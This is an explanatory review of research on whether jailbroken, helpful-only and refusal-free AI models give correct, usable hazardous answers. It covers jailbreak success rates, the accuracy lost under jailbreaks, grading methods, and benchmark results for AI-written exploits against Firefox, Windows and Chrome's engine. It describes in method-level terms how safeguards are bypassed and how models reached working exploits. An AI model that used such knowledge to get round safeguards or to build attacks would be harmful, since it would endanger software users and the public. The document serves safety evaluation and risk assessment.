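# Accurate and Usable Hazardous Output from Jailbroken and Safeguard-Free AI Models: The Public Evidence

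## What counts as a correct and usable hazardous answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software and answer specialist questions in biology and chemistry. Some of these abilities could help a person break into a computer or make a weapon, so developers add safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and many also run separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous inputs or outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model with safeguards to answer a request it should refuse. Researchers usually score jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, which is easy to quote in headlines. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported rates of up to 88%.

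A high jailbreak success rate does not show how dangerous the answers are. An answer that gets past the safeguards may be correct and complete, but it may also be wrong, too vague to follow, or no more useful than a library book. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) and scored the answers in several ways. One family of attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The same family scored 2.7% when a second language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers then read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request. Even the stricter test measured how specific and convincing an answer was, and a false answer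 can be both.

### How a model comes to answer without restraint

A helpful-only model is a version, usually internal to its developer, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Developers test it because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, several results come from an earlier, helpful-only version because refusals tended to lower scores in expert probing, trials with people and some automated biology tests. Those results are an imperfect upper bound on what the models can do, because the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic thinks some of its lapses in scientific judgment may be worse than those of other versions.

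Switching off the filters removes fewer safeguards than using a helpful-only variant, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk, examined two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters off in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that the difference between a helpful-only variant and a model with trained refusals can decide a result. One task tested whether the model could get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The helpful-only variant, which SecureBio calls "railfree", found a known but inconvenient way past one commercial screen in the large majority of attempts. The launch candidate, which still had its trained refusals, declined the task, so anyone who saw only its result would have put the capability at zero.

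A jailbroken model comes closest to what an outsider can get from a commercial service, but it is the hardest to interpret as evidence of capability. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that a bad answer can mean either that the model never had the knowledge or that the jailbreak damaged its performance. Only a baseline from the same model without refusals can distinguish the two. They call the fraction of normal accuracy lost under a jailbreak the jailbreak tax.

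The remaining route is to alter an open-weight model's parameters to remove its refusals. Researchers can then test the same model an attacker could obtain, and no developer can withdraw the copies. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models add little practical security if capable, permissive open models exist. However, a result on an open model holds only for that level of capability.

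"Unrestricted model" covers helpful-only models, models with their filters off, and open-weight models without refusals. It excludes jailbroken models, whose safeguards are still in place. The distinction matters because a correct answer from a helpful-only model shows that the ability exists, but not whether a customer could reach it. When a jailbroken model answers wrongly, we learn only that this attack failed to get a good answer on this occasion.

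### Four questions in one number

Published results often merge four questions:

1. Did the model answer?
2. Was the answer correct?
3. Was it complete and specific enough for its user to carry out?
4. Did it let someone do what they otherwise could not?

An output that passes the first three is actionable. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, describe "success" as a range from non-refusal to a correct, executable and complete capability. They chose the strict end, which requires an answer to be relevant, factually right, in a workable order and sufficiently complete. They then applied an automated version of that standard to answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 51.0% of the sample from one benchmark, 34.7% and 22.1% from two others, and none from the fourth. Nobody independently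 settled who was right in the disputed cases, so these figures measure disagreement, not error rates. They show that two competent teams can report very different levels of danger from the same answers.

A detailed answer can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues also assembled 154 answers in which models, instead of refusing, gave deliberately inaccurate replies that looked harmful. In a follow-up check, 85.7% of those replies counted as detailed enough to follow, compared with 44.6% of a more ordinary set of jailbreak answers. So a response full of quantities and ordered steps may be deliberately inaccurate, and a reader without the relevant training has no reason to suspect it.

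Whether an answer is specific enough therefore depends on the user as well as the text. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. A virologist could act on a plan that a beginner could not. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, counted a conversation as actionable guidance if it contained at least one instructional keyword, such as "procedure", and one scientific keyword, such as a unit of measurement. This crude measure does not account for the user's expertise or check whether quantities are correct. In every domain, at least 96% of the plans written with the model's help passed.

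The fourth question is about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with their other resources, such as the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes a shift from asking whether a model ever emits dangerous content to asking whether it meaningfully increases the harm its users can do.

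A model can give expert-level instruction without giving people material uplift over a search engine. Gupta and colleagues asked specialists to rate the instruction behind model-assisted plans, and the specialists judged it expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones. The study measured uplift by comparing model-assisted plans with those of participants who had only a search engine. It found material uplift, defined as a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, only in the radiological domain.

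### Why a 90% success rate can mean few usable answers

The first three questions combine by multiplication:

$$P(\text{usable}) = P(\text{answer}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{specific enough} \mid \text{correct answer})$$

In a hypothetical test, a jailbreak gets answers to 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, an attack success rate of 90%. If 30% of those answers are correct and 40% of the correct ones are specific enough to act on, the jailbreak yields usable answers to 108 requests, or 10.8%. A second jailbreak gets only 400 answers to the same requests but does less damage to the model, so 80% of its answers are correct and 70% of the correct ones are specific enough to act on. The second jailbreak is more dangerous because it yields 224 usable answers, even though its attack success rate is only 40%.

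Each factor after the first depends on the one before it, so all three must come from the same model, requests and jailbreak. Multiplying one team's success rate by another team's accuracy figure gives a meaningless number. The first factor also depends on how many attempts a study allows. Nguyen and colleagues note that when one success is enough, a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 independent attempts.

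A rate of 10.8% isn't necessarily reassuring either. Its value to an attacker depends on whether they can pick out the 108 good answers from the 900. Someone who asked for code can run it and discard the failures, but someone who asked for a laboratory protocol has 900 plausible documents, 12% of them usable, and finding out which ones requires materials and time and carries some risk of discovery. The formula also doesn't measure uplift, which requires a comparison with people who lacked the model.

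### Five kinds of proof

Grading against an answer key is the most exact method. The examiner counts correct answers to questions with known answers, so grading requires no judgment and anyone with the questions can repeat it. SecureBio's knowledge tests work this way and compare the model's score with those of PhD-level experts. But a question with a settled answer usually covers only a small part of a long task. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, caution that a benchmark score does not establish that a model can carry out an experiment from start to finish. Openly harmful requests also rarely have an answer key, so Nikolić and colleagues trained or instructed models to refuse harmless material, such as school mathematics, and measured accuracy on that. The results are rigorous, but applying them to weapons is an inference.

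Execution means running what the model wrote. For software, this is about the strongest proof available, provided the report is clear about what happened. A proof of concept triggers a flaw, such as by crashing the program, whereas a working exploit gives the attacker control they should not have. A test machine may still be easier to break into than a defended one. In biology, execution can test only the computational parts of the work and a few automated steps. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory runs in which scripts from an OpenAI model directed a robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. These runs validate the scripts but do not test the rest of the work.

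Neither test can be applied to most weapons instructions, so the field relies on expert readers, who can judge a whole plan, including what is missing from it. A good rubric has them score different qualities separately. Anthropic asks its experts for a feasibility score from 0 to 3 and an uplift score from 0 to 4, where 0 uplift means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. But qualified readers disagree. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. With so few readers, an average would hide this disagreement.

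Many studies save money by using a language model to grade answers. Wu and colleagues gave their 154 deliberately inaccurate answers to five existing grading methods, all running on the same model. The methods counted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. The team's own method, which looks up each step on the web, still counted 42%. The researchers assumed the answers were wrong because the models had tried to make them inaccurate, and did not recheck every one, so a few may have been right by accident. An automated verdict that an answer was harmful is therefore weak evidence that it was correct.

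Trials of written plans are the first kind of proof to bear directly on uplift. One group plans with the internet alone, another plans with the internet and the model, and graders score both groups' plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one such trial by Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten participants, up to two days of work, and a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The comparison group is an advance, but the scores still rest on experts' reading of the plans, with all its faults, because nobody carries the plans out. Gupta and colleagues call their specialists' estimates of success "necessarily projective".

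Only laboratory trials test tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to pass on in writing. Volunteers attempt bench work with or without a model, on safe tasks that stand in for parts of a dangerous process. These trials are slow and expensive, and the tasks cover only some of the steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded, after a trial of its protocol, that formal hypothesis tests made no sense for this work, and recommended describing closely where people got stuck. Its researchers also helped volunteers who were stuck or confused, which makes the outcome harder to interpret. Other researchers do run laboratory trials as randomised experiments, so the case against formal tests is disputed.

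The most precise grading methods therefore tend to measure tasks that are furthest from actual harm, with code as the main exception. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that uplift occurs mainly on digital tasks and that physical execution is still a substantial barrier. They also warn against directly comparing estimates from different kinds of study. A fourfold gain on a computer-based test is consistent with no significant gain in laboratory work.

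### The missing transcripts

Readers usually see scores and descriptions rather than the answers behind these results. Publishing an answer good enough to settle the argument would let people use it, and publishing the full exchange would also reveal the jailbreak. Anthropic's card lists order-of-magnitude scaling errors and figures that turned out to be guesses, but not the plans that contained them. Gupta and colleagues do not name their model. Wu and colleagues released their code but could not redistribute two of their three diagnostic test sets, which draw on non-public sources.

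The secrecy is mostly justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results. An outside chemist cannot check whether the grader missed a fatal error, and the results on deliberately inaccurate answers suggest that graders may miss them. Outsiders also cannot search the literature for the same instructions to decide whether the model added anything. Readers of a press account cannot tell whether a vivid example is typical of a thousand answers or the best of them.

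Readers can still check the procedure: who graded, how many graders there were, whether they knew which plans had the model's help, how often they disagreed, and what the comparison was. Developers have been uneven in reporting even these details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and urged developers to be more open where their reporting was thin. Outside testers with privileged access help somewhat. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio kept control of its own methods while OpenAI switched off the filters. Nikolić and colleagues go further, proposing that developers give researchers access to versions without refusals, for use on harmful tasks whose results a machine can verify. Their example is cybersecurity, where an outsider can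 confirm that an exploit works without relying on anyone's judgment.

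## How much accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken

A model often gives worse answers when it is jailbroken than when it has nothing to refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues reported this as a new finding in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), after they tried to reproduce a published attack. Its inventors had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but the answers turned out to be mostly vacuous or incoherent. To test whether jailbreaks in general reduce a model's ability to answer, separately from its willingness, the researchers applied 37 of them to Dolphin, an open-weight model without refusals, and to GPT-4o as it answered 171 harmless exam questions. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of the answers.

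The exam questions had an answer key, but the requests put to Dolphin did not, so a language model graded those answers for how specific and convincing they were. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated graders with human labels and placed this one among the strongest, but it can still give a false answer a high score. Souly and colleagues singled out one of the more elaborate attacks as effective because its answers scored well on this scale. A year later, the same attack caused the largest loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured on school mathematics.

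### Harmless questions with known answers

To measure this loss of accuracy, Nikolić and colleagues (April 2025) made models refuse harmless questions with known answers: 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 grade-school math word problems, and some harder competition mathematics. They either instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models, a family of open-weight models from Meta, to decline a topic. The 70-billion-parameter version then refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems when instructed and 95.5% when trained.

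The test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the model's existing safety training. The model refused 92.8% of math problems that had been reworded to replace apples with bombs. Because odd wording alone might lower a score, its scores on these problems were compared with its scores on the same problems about unicorns and magic potions. All the models tested date from 2024.

The researchers then applied eight attacks and compared each jailbroken model's accuracy with that of the original:

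$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{baseline accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{baseline accuracy}}$$

Jailbroken accuracy here covers only the questions the model answered. Suppose a model normally gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, a baseline of 90%. Under a jailbreak, it answers 600 and gets 450 right. Its jailbroken accuracy is 450 out of 600, or 75%, and the tax is (90 − 75) / 90, or about 17%. The calculation leaves out the 400 refusals because they reflect how well the jailbreak gets the model to answer, not how accurate the answers are.

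The baseline covers all 1,000 questions, but the jailbroken score covers only the 600 on which the attack worked. If those 600 are easier than the rest, this method underestimates the jailbreak tax.

Jailbreaking reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the simplest attack did not reduce accuracy in either biology or school mathematics, while a more elaborate one reduced its mathematics accuracy by more than 90%. With a loss that large, a model that normally solves 93.9% of those problems would solve about 8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost less, at most 26% on the reworded math problems, even though two of the attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time.

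The added refusals are unlikely to have caused this loss of accuracy. The simplest attack restored accuracy to its original level, so the knowledge was still there. The smallest Llama model also scored about the same on unrelated subjects before and after it was made to refuse mathematics (83.6% before, 84.6% after training and 84.1% with the instruction).

Some of the loss may still come from attacks changing the question. An elaborate attack can garble a number in a word problem, which changes the correct answer. To limit this, the researchers included versions of their attacks that were meant to leave the question unchanged, and accuracy still fell substantially. In one example, the model had to calculate how much more one worker would earn than another over 20 shipments. It correctly answered 20 when the question was innocuous. Under a jailbreak, it gave a detailed explanation but split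 the shipments wrongly between pay rates and answered 7.

The biology figures are harder to interpret than the mathematics figures because the biology questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The 70-billion-parameter model's baseline in biology was 79.2%, so a jailbreak that wiped out all its knowledge would produce a tax of only about 68%. In mathematics, where guesses are almost never right, the same loss would produce a tax of almost 100%.

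Neither an attack's success rate nor the model's size predicted how much accuracy the model lost. For most attacks, this loss, called the jailbreak tax, was similarly high across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that more capable models do not have a lower jailbreak tax, but a year later Anthropic's researchers concluded that they do.

### Newer models lose less

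Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models that Anthropic released between May 2025 and February 2026. Most of the attacks came from outside testers trying to break Anthropic's real safeguards, rather than from academic papers. The questions were all harmless and came from five multiple-choice benchmarks, mainly in biology. For every combination of model, attack and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, and they did the same for the baseline. They also ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, again at maximum reasoning effort.

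The table averages the published scores over the five benchmarks. It shows the loss in percentage points (absolute loss) and as a share of normal accuracy (relative loss, which is how the jailbreak tax is calculated). Differences may not match exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Average accuracy when jailbroken | Absolute loss, points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
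| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

A loss in percentage points is easy to confuse with a loss as a share of the model's original accuracy. Haiku 4.5 lost 20.4 points from a starting accuracy of 61.2%, or a third of its original accuracy. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the two figures are nearly equal because the model started closer to 100%.

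An attacker cares mostly about how accurate a model remains after it is jailbroken, and the relative loss can rise even when that accuracy improves. On a benchmark about planning DNA cloning, maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's normal score from 75.8% to 97.0% and its jailbroken score from 62.7% to 73.2%. The relative loss rose from 17% to 25% because the normal score improved more.

That benchmark also accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 7.7% average. On the other four, the average loss was about 3.5%. The published baselines on the cloning test are all multiples of one thirty-third, which suggests it has only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points. I would not put much weight on the difference between 7.7% and 5% or 10%. The fall from a third to under a tenth is much larger than that noise.

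The loss can also be measured by comparing the jailbroken model with a weaker model that has not been jailbroken. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. Part of that advantage came from the extra thinking, which the Sonnet runs did not have. Without it, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored below Sonnet 4.5 on three of the five. Even so, the attacker ended up roughly one or two models lower in Anthropic's range.

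The average loss over the 28 attacks is also what an attacker would expect from picking one at random. A real attacker would prefer attacks that get past the safeguards and reduce accuracy only slightly. Most of the 28 do not get past the filters Anthropic now uses, so many of the losses in the average come from attacks that would fail. The strongest attack known to the researchers barely reduced accuracy on these questions.

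### Why the two studies disagree

The 92% figure is the accuracy loss from the worst attack on mathematics, while the 7.7% figure is an average over different attacks on mostly biological questions. The second study's 28 attacks also did not include the kind that reduced accuracy most in 2025. The two studies therefore do not show that the loss fell from 92% to 7.7% in a year.

The studies also calculate accuracy differently. Zhu and colleagues divide correct answers by all the questions on the test, so a refusal or an unreadable reply counts as an error. In the earlier example, where a model answered 600 of 1,000 questions and got 450 right, their method shows accuracy falling from 90% to 45%, a loss of 50%. The first study's formula counts only answered questions and gives a tax of 17%. The questions were harmless, so refusals may have been rare, but any refusals make Zhu and colleagues'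 figures too high as a measure of damaged ability.

The two studies may disagree about capability because they tested models of different strength. Both used questions from the same biosecurity benchmark. The largest Llama model scored 82.8% on it in 2025, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the Anthropic study, scored 82.2%. The conditions were not identical, but the scores suggest that the most capable model Nikolić and colleagues tested was about as strong as the weakest in the Anthropic study. If models resist losing accuracy only above that level, Nikolić and colleagues could not have seen it.

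Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of their models and found that weaker ones often failed before they reached the science because they could not understand what an elaborate attack was asking. Whether a model understood the question correlated strongly with whether it answered correctly (0.79, where 1 would be perfect). Simpler attacks reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy by a fair amount and the larger models' accuracy by very little. More elaborate attacks, judged by how much text they added to the question, reduced accuracy more for all the models, although the loss was smaller for more capable ones. A good part of the accuracy loss therefore seems to come from poor comprehension, and developers improve comprehension with every release for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks.

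### Recall and reasoning

Zhu and colleagues measured how much benchmark questions require reasoning rather than recall by comparing each model's score when it had to answer at once with its best score when it could reason first. Reasoning added 25 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions but only about one point on the biosecurity benchmark, so the biosecurity questions mostly test recall.

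Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that required reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 12.0% on the recall questions and 21.8% on the graduate-level ones. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6 without extra thinking, which lost 6% and 17%. Haiku 4.5 lost a lot of accuracy on every type of question, which is consistent with its trouble understanding the questions.

The researchers call this pattern suggestive. It rests on five benchmarks, which differ in length and subject as well as in how much reasoning they need. The pattern is also less clear at maximum thinking, where Opus 4.6 lost only 5.5% on the graduate-level questions and its one large loss was on the cloning problems, whose text is very long.

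Nikolić and colleagues had found no such pattern when they compared easier with harder mathematics. The worst attack removed more than 80% of the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but it removed even more on grade-school word problems. I don't think this contradicts the later result. Even a grade-school word problem takes several steps, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, so they were comparing easier reasoning with harder reasoning.

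How much this loss limits misuse depends on the user's expertise. Someone who knows the field but lacks a particular fact needs recall, which jailbreaks leave almost intact in the better models. A beginner needs the model to adapt a plan, identify what is missing and diagnose failures. The evidence suggests that jailbreaks still impair this kind of help, though less with each new model.

### How small errors add up

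Most harmful projects take many steps, and a modest loss on single questions can become a large one over a long procedure. Suppose a procedure has 50 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that the whole procedure is right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 61%. If a jailbreak lowers the rate per step to 97%, that chance drops to 22%. The model lost only 2% of its accuracy on each step, but it lost 64% of its accuracy on the task. In general, if each of $n$ steps loses a fraction $t$ of its accuracy, the whole loses

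$$1 - (1 - t)^n$$

If the average losses in Anthropic's study applied to every step of a ten-step task, the success rate would fall by 55% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking and by 98% for Haiku 4.5. These figures are only illustrative, because benchmark questions are deliberately hard, while many steps in a real procedure are routine, and a jailbreak may not reduce accuracy on those.

The formula also shows why a small drop from near-100% accuracy can matter in a long task, where errors compound. On the graduate-level science questions, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, which means its error rate rose by two-thirds, from 7.6% to 12.7%.

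In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6. The model had to use tools, delegate parts of the work to other copies of itself and write up a result. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks, the average relative loss was 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on single questions. The losses ranged from under 2% to 76%, depending on the attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest compounding as one possible reason for the larger average loss, but they did not test that explanation.

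The 40% figure could be too low or too high. The agents followed the attacks' instructions only part of the time, so a real monitor would have caught many of these runs, and an attack that stayed hidden throughout might reduce accuracy more. But the researchers adapted attacks designed for single questions, and a skilled attacker might find versions that reduce accuracy less. The researchers attribute one of the large losses to a conflict between the attack and the task instructions, which someone could probably fix.

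Earlier evidence on multi-step tasks showed little loss of accuracy. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) paired each of 110 malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, with a harmless task on the same topic. Each task required two to eight different tools, all simulated, and the score came mostly from fixed checks, such as whether the model had sent a message to the right address. Under one simple attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks that it did not refuse and 82% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, a relative loss of about 6%.

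Errors did not compound here, which suggests that compounding is avoidable, but the tasks were forgiving. They were short and, according to the researchers, relatively easy. The simulated tools also reported mistakes, so a model that asked for a nonexistent file received an error message and could try again. GPT-4o made good use of these messages, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo invented details more often and recovered less well.

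In the 50-step example, where the jailbroken model gets 97% of steps right, correcting four out of five errors in this way would raise the effective rate per step to 99.4% and the chance of getting the whole procedure right from 22% to 74%. That is better than the undamaged model's 61% with nobody checking. For a long task, finding mistakes in time to fix them may therefore matter more than how much accuracy the model loses when jailbroken. This is easier with code than with a laboratory procedure, which may fail days later without any sign of which step was wrong.

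Repeated attempts help for the same reason. When Andriushchenko and colleagues let GPT-4o try each malicious task five times and kept the best result, its average score, with refusals included, rose from 70.7% to 83.7%. However, they used a scoring program to pick the best result, and an attacker may not have one.

### Whether a safety argument can count on the loss

Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a model is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbreaks damaging the model's performance. They recommend that risk assessments assume a jailbroken model loses no accuracy unless someone has tested that particular model, jailbreak and task.

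Their evidence is limited to models from one company, which also ran the study. The researchers expect the trend to hold for other developers' models but have not shown it. The main tests also use only harmless multiple-choice questions, which may make the loss look too small. In the two-stage versions of the prompts, the model received the answer options in an ordinary follow-up message, outside the jailbreak. A model that had half understood the question could use those options to work out the answer, but it would have no such list when asked for a written plan.

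Keeping the best of ten prompts probably inflates the jailbroken models' scores as well. The baseline had the same advantage, but jailbroken scores may vary more from prompt to prompt, in which case picking the highest raises them more. The researchers justify the choice by saying that a determined attacker would tune the prompt too. This is partly fair, since an attacker could find a good prompt by practising on harmless questions with known answers, as the study did, but they wouldn't know whether it worked equally well on the harmful one.

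Testing a model on harmless questions also cannot show what it does when it recognises harm partway through a task. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o start on a task that called for a message encouraging self-harm, then write one discouraging it. The deliberately inaccurate answers that Wu and colleagues collected are a more deceptive form of the same behaviour. Neither would appear in a biology exam, because nothing in the exam gives the model a reason to hold back. A jailbroken model may therefore lose additional accuracy on harmful requests, and neither study of the jailbreak tax measured that loss on genuinely harmful tasks.

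As of the end of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication on another developer's models. The closest recent work, *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), studies models whose refusals have been removed rather than bypassed. It compared the performance of two open-weight models on security tasks with that of altered versions marketed as refusal-free, and found no consistent gain or loss. There are also no comparable figures for the more capable models Anthropic has released since Opus 4.6.

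Despite these gaps, the recommendation seems right to me, mainly because a developer can strengthen its filters but can't control which jailbreak an attacker uses. Both studies included jailbreaks that caused almost no loss of accuracy. The loss also shrank with nearly every step up in capability, so a safety case that relied on it would get weaker as the model became more dangerous. It is still unclear how much protection the loss gives in long tasks without feedback. The 40% figure is the only direct measurement of this on a recent model, and the researchers call it preliminary.

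## Exploit code that was run and worked

Researchers can run exploit code and see whether it works, so the evidence on software attacks is firmer than that on biology or chemistry. It also shows models improving quickly. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely write exploits even with most defences off. By September, Anthropic's best model succeeded in more than half of its runs on a difficult set of browser flaws. Most of these results come from models with their filters off.

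### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Most of the tests start with a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed, which security researchers call an N-day. A zero-day is a flaw the maker does not yet know about. N-days stay dangerous because many people install updates late, and because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. They can then write a proof of concept, which usually does no more than crash the program.

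Turning a crash into a working exploit is much harder. The attacker has to convert uncontrolled damage to the program's memory into a limited ability to read or change it, extend that ability past the program's defences, and make the computer run code of the attacker's choosing. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this process into 16 capabilities and tests each separately to show where a model gets stuck.

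Graders confirm a proof of concept by running it on both the vulnerable and patched versions of the software. If it also crashes the patched version, the model has hit a different bug. To test a working exploit, graders typically place a random secret where it can be read only with unauthorised control, and the model has to retrieve it. Fluent but false answers, like those that fooled automated graders of jailbreaks, fail these tests.

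Determining which flaw an exploit used still requires some judgement. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to identify the flaw from the full record of each successful attempt. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample by hand. One model agreed with them in all 58 cases and the other in 56.

### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reported how well six of Anthropic's models could attack 18 recently patched flaws in the Firefox browser. The strongest was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The public models ran with safeguards off, but the researchers do not specify whether they also removed the refusals learned in training.

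Each model received the patch and two builds of Firefox's JavaScript engine (the component that runs code from web pages), one from before the fix and one from after it. The models had no internet access and got three attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview produced a working proof of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11, and the older Opus 4.5 for 2.

The researchers then asked for working exploits. Mythos Preview wrote 8, Opus 4.8 wrote 2, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1 each. The other two models wrote none. Opus 4.8 was close behind Mythos Preview in crashes but exploited a quarter as many flaws.

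Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla released the updated browser a median of 19 days after publishing these patches in its source code. An attacker with this model could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before users could install the fix. By comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

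Windows is a harder target because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from compiled programs and partial reconstructions of them. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that were newer than the models' training data. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of the machine. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed Windows using 13 of the flaws, Opus 4.8 using 15 and Mythos Preview using 18.

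Only Mythos Preview took complete control, using eight of the flaws, for $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 built most of the necessary parts in several attempts but could not combine them. The grading was less mechanical than for Firefox. A program checked whether the exploit had gained full privileges on a fresh machine, and then a language model reran the exploit and read its source to rule out cheating or the use of a different flaw.

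Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and it took complete control through one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". That takeover contradicts Microsoft's rating, but proofs of concept that only cause a crash do not, because the ratings concern exploits.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". The results support the claim about speed better than the one about expertise, because no beginner took part. Anthropic's security researchers chose the flaws, set up the vulnerable machines and built the tools that ran and checked the code.

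### Two larger benchmarks

Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The models received the patch for each flaw, and the engine's usual defences stayed on. Each model had three runs per flaw, of up to 300 turns each. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution through 18 flaws. In a second set of runs, the test software prompted models to continue when they stopped early and to wrap up near the end. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws in that set.

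Cheng and colleagues combine the two sets and report 21 of 41. That figure better measures what the model can reach with six runs, while 18 is fairer for comparison with other tests. None of the eight public models achieved full code execution in either set. GPT-5.5 did so once, when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's coding tool.

To count as a success, an exploit had to work in three rounds while the grader rearranged the program's memory, so a single lucky hit was not enough. One of Mythos Preview's exploits was more reliable than any publicly known exploit for the same flaw. Lee told Anthropic that he and another expert had once considered the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. The model was therefore probably not repeating something from its training data.

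*ExploitBench* still simplifies the attacker's job by supplying the patch and running the engine outside a full browser. Success is equivalent to taking over one browser tab, not the whole computer. The comparison between models may also be uneven, because Lee and Brumley used the public models through ordinary commercial access, where safeguards may have lowered some scores.

*ExploitGym* covers far more software, with 898 flaws that Wang and colleagues collected from everyday programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. They switched off the filters on the commercial models but could not remove trained refusals, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the tasks. For each task, the model was given an input that triggered the flaw and had one two-hour attempt. Standard defences were off in the main test, and the researchers then reran the successful tasks with defences on.

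| Model | Took control by any route | Took control through the intended flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
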